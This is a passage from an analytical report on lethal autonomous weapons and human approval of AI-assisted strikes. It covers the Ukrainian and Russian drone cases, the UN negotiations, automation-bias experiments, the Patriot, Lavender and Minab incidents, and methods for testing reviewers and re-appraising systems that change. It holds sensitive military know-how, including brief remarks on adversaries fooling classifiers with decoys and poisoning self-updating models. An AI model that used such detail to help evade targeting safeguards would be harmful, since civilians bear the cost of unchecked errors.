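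The comparison with a blind shell is fair, but it doesn't settle whether a person must approve each strike, because a weapon can have AI that looks for civilians and still need a person's approval. Suppose that a tired soldier mistakes 4 per cent of civilian vehicles for military ones and a classifier mistakes 2 per cent. Letting the classifier decide alone would halve the errors the soldier would make alone. If a strike requires both to agree, the error rate can't exceed 2 per cent, even if the soldier copies the classifier every time, and it will be lower if the soldier recognises any of the vehicles that fool the classifier.

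Requiring the soldier and the machine to agree also means rejecting more real targets, and it takes the soldier's time. These drawbacks may sometimes justify removing her from the decision, but the machine's greater accuracy does not. Every copy of the software also has the same fault, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary. If 1,000 drones carry a classifier that mistakes irrigation pipes for launch tubes, all of them endanger the same farmers at once.

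### Jamming and speed

The strongest practical argument for relaxing the rule is that a person cannot approve a use of force when the radio link is lost. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. Drone pilots are also prime targets, so a weapon that doesn't need one may save soldiers' lives.

Jamming doesn't always prevent approval, though. In the Ukrainian test described earlier, the drones had to lock on at least 500 metres from the vehicle. At 20 metres a second, a drone covers that distance in 25 seconds. A pilot who picks the vehicle just before the link fails has approved the target, and the drone only finishes the flight. Some drones already trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. If the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, the drone can fly home or land.

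These answers leave a hard case, in which an army hides its rocket launchers beneath a powerful jammer, too far away for drones controlled by cable. The launchers would be safe from every drone that needs approval. A strict rule would therefore encourage jamming, and soldiers and civilians within range of the rockets would suffer as a result. A commander holding the middle position could still send drones to search for launchers for a short time in an area she has checked. If she can't check the area, only the permissive position would let her attack, without knowing who is there. Her lack of information is a reason for more caution, so it shouldn't be the basis for an exception.

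The argument from the enemy's conduct is weaker. The duty to spare civilians does not lapse when the other side ignores it. An enemy's use of autonomous weapons may show that an army needs faster defences, but shooting down drones endangers far fewer civilians than hunting for people does. Small Wars Journal warns that fighting could also escalate as suddenly as a stock market "flash crash" if both sides automate their replies, leaving nobody time to calm it.

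### The "Terminator mode" claim

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that autonomous drones had killed human soldiers for the first time. Its source, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described a test about two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters flew to the front with their communications cut, set to destroy everything they found. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. After piloted drones inspected the area, the attackers concluded that the quadcopters had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed "one truck".

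Kokhanovskyy did make this claim, but it has not been established as true. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) presents it as a manufacturer's confirmation, but a drone maker has an interest in impressive stories about drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. The later flight could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but other weapons might have hit them in a heavily contested area. In August, two months after the report, Al-Monitor (2026) wrote that experts still knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly.

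If the account is true, the important human decision was the choice of area. Drones set to destroy everything don't distinguish soldiers from anyone else, so the test could have been lawful only if the people who planned it had good reason to believe that the area contained no civilians and no wounded or surrendering soldiers.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. The explosion killed two men and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that it then chose its exact target itself.

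| Statement | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A drone attack killed three civilians | Dated attack, named victim, photographs of the aftermath | Established |
| Some Molniya drones used in the city carried Nvidia minicomputers | Reporters photographed the modules in two recovered drones, and Nvidia identified them | Established for those two drones |
| The fatal drone had such a computer and no antenna | Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage | Probable, but the evidence comes from one side in the war |
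| Its software could recognise and attack objects such as propane tanks | Ukrainian officials read the unencrypted code | Probable, on the same evidence |
| It was aiming at propane tanks when it crashed | Experts judged this "most likely" | Inferred |

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. The missing antenna is weaker evidence of autonomous targeting than it seems, because older drones that fly to programmed coordinates don't need one either. A camera and stored pictures of the terrain might be used only for navigation. The best evidence is therefore the code, but the public has only the officials' description of it.

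Headlines about a drone "guided entirely" by AI can also mislead readers about what went wrong, because people chose the petrol station. Local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps, as well as military recruitment centres. Nobody has shown that the drone selected the three victims, and it seems to have hit the wall by accident on its way to something else. Human approval protects civilians only when the person giving it is trying to protect them, and a Russian officer asked to approve each target might well have approved this one.

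### The negotiations at the United Nations

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report that lists elements for a future instrument. The group did not decide whether that instrument should be binding.

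The group's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system affects how specific an approval needs to be. According to the chair's explanation, recorded in an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. If officers pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a specific group of targets. If they name only a category, such as missile carriers, and the weapon decides which objects to attack within it, the weapon meets the definition. This doesn't make it illegal, but the group's requirements on human judgement, testing and accountability would apply to it. By this definition, the drone hunting tanks in one valley is autonomous, even though France might class it as a weapon with some autonomy.

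The ICRC praised the July draft for requiring both human judgement and tests in realistic, variable conditions. It regards such tests as essential to meaningful human control. The final text was weaker than some governments had hoped. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that human judgement doesn't mean constant direct control of a weapon. Russia said each state should decide the form of control for itself.

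The treaty's review conference then had to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, and about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, one objection was enough to block it. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici"*, relaying the Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed the talks from the first day, while diplomats described the Americans as looking for a compromise. China and Iran supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. The article is unclear about Britain, France and Germany, since it describes European and NATO states as open to a protocol but lists all three among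 the opponents of a binding law.

Early on 21 November 2026 the conference agreed on a two-year mandate. Government experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding instrument, which 163 states had voted for in a General Assembly committee the month before.

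The mandate goes further than the previous one, which only let the experts formulate elements of an instrument. But the new text also needs consensus, so the states that blocked a binding mandate in November can block a binding protocol in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as the opponents of cluster munitions did in 2008. Its rules could be stricter, but they would probably not bind the countries with the largest arsenals of autonomous weapons. For now, no treaty specifically requires a person to approve each target, and the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons.

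### Nuclear weapons

Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

It is easier to promise that a person will approve every nuclear launch than to promise the same for drones. Decisions about nuclear launches are extremely rare, so approving them doesn't require a large staff, and a country with missile submarines at sea can survive an attack and retaliate later. The possible harm is also so great that even a small reduction in the risk of error justifies a long delay.

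In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles and because ground radar showed nothing. He had information beyond the satellite data and enough time to use it. A leader making the final decision today may have only minutes, and may depend on software that has already labelled the radar signals. The word "informing" in the three countries' promise therefore matters because it extends human involvement to the warning the leader receives. The commitment between Biden and Xi mentions only the decision to use the weapons.

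## Whether human validation catches errors, and how to make it do so

Human review prevents a wrong strike only if the reviewer withholds approval when the software is wrong. Before using the software in operations, a unit can measure how often she does so.

### The detection rate

A reviewer's detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs she rejects. In the invented surveillance chain described earlier, 495 of the classifier's 590 daily alerts are false. About 50 of these false alerts get past the analyst if d is 0.9, and about 248 if d is 0.5.

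An analyst could reach a detection rate of 1 by rejecting everything, so testers also need r, the share of correct outputs that she rejects. The two rates together determine what is left on the list:

| d | r | Civilian vehicles approved | Military vehicles approved | Military share of approved list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 495 | 95 | 16 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 248 | 48 | 16 per cent |
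| 0.5 | 0.1 | 248 | 86 | 26 per cent |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 | 86 | 63 per cent |
| 0.98 | 0.1 | 10 | 86 | 90 per cent |

An analyst who rejects half of the false alerts and half of the correct ones shortens the list but leaves the same proportion of false alerts in it, as random rejection would. Even with a detection rate of 0.9, more than a third of the vehicles she approves are civilian.

At r = 0.1, the analyst also wrongly rejects about ten military vehicles a day, one of which may be a rocket launcher. These mistakes matter more as the software improves. Suppose a better classifier raises 100 alerts, of which only five are false. With d at 0.9 and r at 0.1, she would reject four or five false alerts and nine or ten correct ones. That may still be worthwhile before a strike, because the unit can look again at a rejected vehicle but can't undo an attack.

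A reviewer needs almost ten hours to check 590 alerts at a minute each. At ten seconds each she needs 98 minutes, but in ten seconds she can do little more than look at the same picture the classifier got wrong.

### Why the approval rate reveals little

The approval rate is much easier to count than d or r, so a commander may be tempted to judge the safeguard by it. Suppose that three units each review 1,000 outputs and approve 99 per cent of them:

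| Unit | Wrong outputs | What the reviewer rejects | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | All 10 wrong outputs | 0 |
| B | 100 | 10 of the wrong outputs | 90 |
| C | 0 | 10 correct outputs | 0 |

Unit A has good software and an excellent reviewer. Unit B has poor software and a reviewer who misses nine errors in ten. Unit C has perfect software, and its reviewer only does harm. If w is the share of outputs that are wrong, then:

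approval rate = w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − r)

One number isn't enough to determine three unknown quantities. A low approval rate is just as ambiguous, since a careful reviewer may be checking bad software or an overly suspicious one may be rejecting good software. To estimate d and r, the unit has to know the right answer for some outputs.

### Experiments with automated aids

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes the same design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students in a simple flight simulator had to track a target, watch gauges and respond when they passed points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of 100 events and also gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that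 the gauges and map were always right.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3 per cent), while those with it missed 2.44 (41 per cent). Accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted the aid's six wrong instructions, but students with the aid still followed an average of 3.92 of them and so detected about 35 per cent.

The aid still improved the students' work overall. Those who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so removing it would have caused more errors than it prevented. Students may have followed the aid because checking took effort. Blind faith doesn't seem to be the reason, since they thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events when it actually announced 94 per cent.

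Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. An appraiser who interviews operators about how they check a system may therefore get a sincere but misleading answer.

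A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. People tended to perform better with more automation while it worked and worse when it failed. The harm was most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The recommendation software in the invented chain does this. A cautious project could limit the software to prioritisation, show the officer the evidence for each vehicle and let her propose the strike herself.

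Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex work, because the behaviour of complex systems emerges from many interacting parts. Their objection is a good reason to test the officer on the actual system, but not a reason to assume that she will do better than the people in the experiments.

Keeping a person involved in the last step may help them stay alert. In the simulation described in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task this way than under full automation, but this doesn't show that they would notice if the computer had picked the wrong target.

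### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring systems. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

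Vaccaro and colleagues found that the result of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. In one experiment they cite, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. With the same interface, people recognised fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine.

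These averages don't show that human validation makes strikes more dangerous. Most of the experiments let people replace the AI's answer with their own, so they could introduce new errors. An officer who can only approve or reject a proposed strike can't add a wrong target to the list. Still, the pattern supports the earlier point that a person adds most protection when she has information the software lacks.

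Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an analysis of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis*). It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers and shows much the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

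The new analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work. That supports giving the officer a separate question, such as whether anyone has moved into the area, instead of asking her to repeat the classifier's work. The evidence is tentative, partly because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. Another reason is that AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage.

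### Experiments with military decisions

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; final version 2024). Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then usually received a recommendation, which the instructions attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

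People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers on its advice. Their estimated chance of doing so peaked at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators more trusting without teaching them when to be suspicious. But these figures include changes from wrong to right, so they aren't error rates.

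*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) does separate good advice from bad. It compares 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who did the same task in 2025, with 702 university-educated participants of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. These shares include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. Their detection rates were therefore about 0.92 and 0.82.

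These results are encouraging for human validation, but the cadets were looking at drawings of aircraft in a classroom exercise. The surveys were three years apart, and the experiment can't show whether military training caused the difference. It didn't measure errors of omission.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The number of trials suggests that this count includes cases in which the AI agreed with a person's correct first answer, so there was no reason to change it. The figure therefore probably overstates how often people kept wrong answers.

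Cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answers when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but an exaggerated test report could weaken both expert appraisal and human validation, because it would allow a bad system into service and then lead officers to trust it.

Expertise and realistic tasks may reduce automation bias more generally. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine relied on paid online participants, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Project teams can't assume that their analysts will behave like either group, especially near the end of a night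 shift.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed its two crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

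A British military inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power.

The crew's role resembled human validation, but they had few ways to prove the machine wrong. The missing identification signal seemed to confirm the machine's false classification. A more sceptical crew might have waited for the aircraft to change course, but they could have died if it had been a real missile.

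Being more sceptical of a system's output isn't always safer. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

### The reported Lavender checks in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to pick out suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The army rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts examined each target independently.

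In a footnote drawing on a Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues say the reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. Without records of the individual reviews, outsiders can't establish how long the checks usually took.

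The accounts differ on where the failure lay. If officers checked only whether a target was a man, they could have caught a woman whom the system had listed, but they would have missed every wrongly listed man. If commanders accepted a low level of confidence, an officer could follow the rules carefully and still approve many wrong names. More time per case wouldn't fix that. The threshold would have to change, and the officer would need evidence that didn't come from the system.

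### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which reports the findings of a Bloomberg investigation. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound.

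Much of what outsiders know about the cause comes from anonymous officials who described the Pentagon's internal inquiry to Bloomberg. By their account, the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by about 2017, and a football pitch and brightly painted structures in 2018. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system that didn't feed the main database.

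Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People seem to have relied on a check that nobody was making, as with the Nimrod's safety case.

Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the target by itself, although early commentary suggested that an algorithm had identified the school as a target. AI may still have contributed by allowing the military to work faster than it could check its work. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list preparation that could previously take hours.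 Nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site.

The legal judgement is also in dispute. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN body to which the mission reported. The Pentagon began its inquiry in March but had still not published the results in July, when The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report on the delays.

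If the officials' account is right, an officer who compared the proposed target with the database would have found that they matched. She could have checked every field carefully and still approved the strike. Without a recent image or the 2019 note, she would almost never have caught this kind of error.

### Information that the reviewer will use

Validators need access to independent information, but the students in the flight simulator had perfect instruments in front of them and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. In a second experiment, Skitka added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for half the participants, which had no measurable effect.

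The approval step should therefore require the officer to use the second source. For example, she might have to record what a patrol said about a vehicle before the software accepts her approval. She could still enter a careless answer, so the information also needs to be easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. So a long explanation of why the classifier labelled the vehicle "military" could be worse than a recent photograph from another angle.

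For a building, the screen could show the date of the latest image, the date its use was last confirmed, and any conflicting notes from other databases. Palantir has reportedly added tools to Maven that check the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies, and an anonymous source told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some. This could help reviewers, provided they don't treat the absence of a warning as proof that the site is military.

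### A judgement before the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees the label "military" first may look for features that support it. *Trusting the Tool* reports that having reviewers record their own judgement before the software shows its answer reduces over-reliance. Participants in the West Point experiment also judged first, so its low error rates may not apply to a screen that shows the software's answer from the start.

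In the invented chain, the method would also require the unit to mix in vehicles that the classifier labelled civilian. If the analyst saw only flagged vehicles, she would know that the hidden label was always "military". The unit could add a dozen civilian-labelled vehicles to the dozen at the top of the list, which would take her 12 more minutes at a minute each. This might also reveal a few military vehicles that the classifier missed.

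When her answer differs from the software's, somebody has to resolve the disagreement. If she can switch to the machine's answer with one click, much of the benefit may disappear. For a proposed strike, a safer rule is to hold the vehicle back until she or a colleague finds further evidence. This causes more delay and more missed targets, so the method suits a short list better than all 590 alerts.

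### Limits on workload

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, and some targets had been prepared earlier, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. But officials told Bloomberg that the pace reduced the time available for final checks.

The invented chain illustrates how limiting an analyst's workload can reduce mistaken approvals. Suppose an analyst has six hours and needs a minute per alert, so she reviews 360 of the day's 590. With d at 0.9 and r at 0.1, she approves about 52 military vehicles and 30 civilian ones. Her commander then tells her to review all 590 in the same six hours, which leaves about 37 seconds per alert. If d falls to 0.7, she approves about 86 military vehicles and 149 civilian ones. Reviewing every alert at this pace therefore adds 34 military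 vehicles and 119 civilian ones to the list.

The fall to 0.7 is an assumption, and testers would need to measure the actual fall. They could then set a maximum number of cases per hour and a maximum shift length. Software should enforce these limits by holding back the remaining cases, because an officer under pressure may find it hard to stop the queue herself. The unit also has to decide in advance how to handle an urgent case at the back of the queue. The sensible choice is to move it forward or call another reviewer, since skipping the review would remove the safeguard when the unit is busiest.

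### A second reviewer

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act prohibits acting on an identification from certain systems that recognise people remotely, for example by their faces, unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum, and doesn't cover purely military systems.

When two analysts must both approve an alert and each catches nine in ten false alerts, only about five of the 495 false alerts get through if their errors are independent. They also reject about 18 of the 95 military vehicles, if r is 0.1 for each. If the second analyst misses half of the false alerts the first one missed, about 25 get through. If she misses all of them because she has the same blurred picture, about 50 get through, the same as with one analyst.

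Skitka's second experiment gives reason not to assume that two people check independently. It compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs, and adding a second person reduced neither kind of error. However, the pairs shared one screen, and the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve. The AI Act requires separate verification, but the pairs were not verifying each instruction separately. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding a second person at the same desk, but little evidence about a reviewer who works in another room, has a different source of information and can't see her colleague's answer.

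### Authority to refuse

An officer may recognise an error and still approve it if refusing takes even a little more effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. A screen that lets an officer approve a strike with one click but requires a form to refuse it therefore makes approval more likely. A fair design requires equal effort for both.

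Threatening officers with blame is unlikely to be enough to make them catch errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

Formally protecting refusals seems sensible, though there is little direct evidence that it helps officers detect a higher share of errors. The officer's immediate superior shouldn't be able to reverse a refusal without recording new information about the target. The unit should also keep refusal rates out of performance assessments. Otherwise, a low rate could become a goal, even though it doesn't show whether the officer was right.

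### Training for failures

Training helped in Skitka's second experiment, but only when it covered automation bias. Participants who learned about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with the usual training and 3.31 for those told only that they must verify every instruction. None of the training reduced the number of events that participants missed when the aid gave no alert.

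That leaves a serious gap in the invented chain, because a vehicle the software doesn't flag may be a launcher. Analysts need practice searching whole images as well as checking alerts. They also need to practice with a frozen camera, an old map and a failed data link, ideally without advance warning. The Patriot crew's lack of practice with false alarms shows why exercises should include harmless objects that the system labels dangerous with high confidence.

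Analysts should work some sessions with the classifier switched off. An analyst who has not sorted vehicles by hand for a year may be unable to take over when the software fails, and may find it harder to recognise its mistakes. These sessions take time away from real alerts, so a unit that includes them in the working day has to accept a shorter list of alerts.

### Planting known errors

Airport security services project images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A unit can test its analyst in a similar way by adding to her queue vehicles whose identity it already knows. Five wrongly labelled vehicles a day would add about five minutes to her work. If she rejected 45 of 50 over ten days, the estimate of d would be 0.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.78 to 0.97.

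The planted cases should look like the classifier's real mistakes. A bus labelled "tank" would be too easy to spot. The unit should also plant correctly labelled vehicles to measure r, since an analyst who expects traps may start to reject too many labels. Software must remove every planted case as soon as the analyst has answered, before it can reach the recommendation stage.

Planting test cases is mainly a way to measure analysts' vigilance. It may also improve vigilance if analysts see their mistakes soon afterwards, but this is less certain. If managers use the results mainly to punish people, analysts will probably put more effort into recognising planted cases than civilian lorries.

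### Testing the reviewer and the software together

Before deployment, testers should compare analysts without the software, the software without analysts, and both together, to see whether the analysts' approval adds anything. The analysts should be people who will do the job, working in its real conditions and with their second source of information.

The wrong outputs in the test should be the classifier's own errors, which may be hard for people too. Testers already know the right answers, so they can calculate d and r for each condition, such as dust, snow and dusk. They can also give analysts randomly assigned versions of the screen, for example with and without the software's label at the start. Comparing the versions would give the project better evidence about a remedy than an experiment with students and a flight simulator.

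An average can hide large differences between analysts. If ten analysts each examine 20 false alerts and catch 180 of the 200, their average detection rate is 0.9, but one may have caught all 20 and another only 12. Testing one analyst 200 times would not reveal these differences, which matter because a driver's safety depends on who is on duty.

The share of wrong outputs in the test also affects the result. According to a research review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A test in which half the labels are wrong will therefore probably overstate how well analysts do when one in 100 is wrong. To include 60 errors at that realistic rate, testers need 6,000 outputs. At a minute each, reviewing them takes 100 hours, or ten hours each if ten analysts split the work.

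Better software can also bring a smaller benefit than its developers promise. Suppose a new classifier reduces the number of false alerts from 495 to 50 a day, but the analysts become less watchful and d falls from 0.9 to 0.5. About 25 false alerts a day would then get past them instead of 50, so cutting the software's false alerts by about 90% would only halve the number that reaches the next stage.

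The assurance case should include the test results and the conditions under which testers obtained them. A useful claim might be that analysts reject at least 85 per cent of false alerts when they review no more than 40 an hour and can contact a patrol. The same tests measure the error rate after review, which the project needs to set its referral threshold. If the analysts fall short, the project can change the screen, reduce their workload or give them better information, and test again. If they still fall short, the authority should not count the approval step as a safeguard and should decide whether the software is safe enough to use without it.

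## When an approved system changes

An appraisal covers one version of the software, in one set of conditions, with one group of reviewers. Any of these can change after the authority has approved the system, sometimes without any change to the software. The unit may then be relying on an approval for a system or situation that no longer exists. This can happen when someone updates the model, the inputs change, the enemy adapts, the system learns in service, or operators find a new use for it.

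### How an appraisal goes out of date

An update is the easiest change to notice, because the unit can compare the installed file with the one the appraisers tested, but its effects are easy to underestimate. Suppose the supplier of the invented vehicle classifier delivers a new version that wrongly lists 60 civilian vehicles a day instead of 99. If 50 of the 60 are white pick-ups, the risk to each of the 900 pick-ups on the road has risen from 3.3 to 5.6 per cent, even though the total number of wrongly listed vehicles has fallen. Appraisers should run both versions on the same images and examine every vehicle that only the new version gets wrong. They should also recheck the confidence scores, since a referral threshold chosen for the old version may send the analyst the wrong cases. If only the map has changed, appraisers can repeat just the tests that depend on it.

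The authority can agree in advance which small changes the supplier may make and which tests each must pass. Richard and colleagues cite guidance from the US medical regulator on such plans for medical devices.

Inputs can change while the software stays the same. Snow is an obvious change, and if the classifier's approval doesn't cover it, the unit should stop using the classifier the day snow first falls. Gradual changes are harder to see in the output. If a dusty summer adds 20 false alerts a day and hides 20 military vehicles, the military list still has 199 entries because the two errors cancel out in the count.

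To detect such a change, the unit needs vehicles whose identity it has confirmed by other means. Suppose patrols confirm 50 civilian vehicles a day, and the unit will suspend the classifier if it mislabels 23 or more out of 1,500. If the error rate is still 1 per cent and errors are independent, the chance of a needless suspension is about 3 per cent. If the rate has doubled, the check has about a 92 per cent chance of detecting it, but confirming 1,500 vehicles takes a month. The unit should therefore also watch the conditions, such as the weather, the camera settings and the share of white pick-ups, which it can check every day.

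An enemy who understands the classifier will look for errors that nobody notices. A rocket launcher under a new kind of cover never appears on the list, so the first sign may be a rocket fired from a field where the software found nothing. A captured decoy or an unexplained radar track could also reveal the change. One confirmed case is enough reason to act, because the enemy will repeat whatever worked. Until security specialists have tested the classifier against the new cover, the unit should stop treating the software's failure to find a launcher as evidence that none is there. If the enemy begins to hide launchers in farm lorries, lawyers should also review the system again, because a classifier retrained to find them would probably endanger more farmers.

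Most AI systems are static, meaning they learn from fixed data before deployment. Homeland Security News Wire contrasts them with continual learning systems, which keep updating from new data in service. If the classifier updated itself every night, the unit would use 30 untested versions in a month. The enemy could influence the updates with decoys, and a tired analyst's wrong approvals could become training examples. Repeating a fixed set of tests after each update would expose a general decline, but not a weakness against a decoy that the set doesn't contain. It is safer to collect examples in service, train a new version elsewhere and have appraisers test it before the unit installs it. This slows adaptation, which could lead to deaths if the enemy changes its methods every week.

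Operators can also make an appraisal irrelevant by using an approved system for a new purpose. Suppose a transport officer starts sending convoys along roads where the classifier shows no military vehicles. The short assurance case described earlier covered civilian vehicles wrongly labelled military, not missed launchers. Access logs, new data connections or a conversation with the transport officer can reveal this practice. The unit should suspend it until appraisers have measured how often the classifier misses launchers. A new use that supports attacks also needs a legal review.

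Any of these changes could force the authority to withdraw the system, which is practical only if people can work without it. The *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* recommends that soldiers keep training in the basic skills of their trade so that they can fight without AI. It also recommends training them to recognise when an AI function is degraded, corrupted or inadequate, and to take over.

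### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Agents can also change in ways that nobody declares, which is one reason they weaken the eight assumptions that Richard and colleagues found behind established testing methods. The researchers took 240 practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, interviewed about a dozen experts, and asked what each practice assumes about the system under test. The assumptions fall into four groups.

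| Group | What established tests assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
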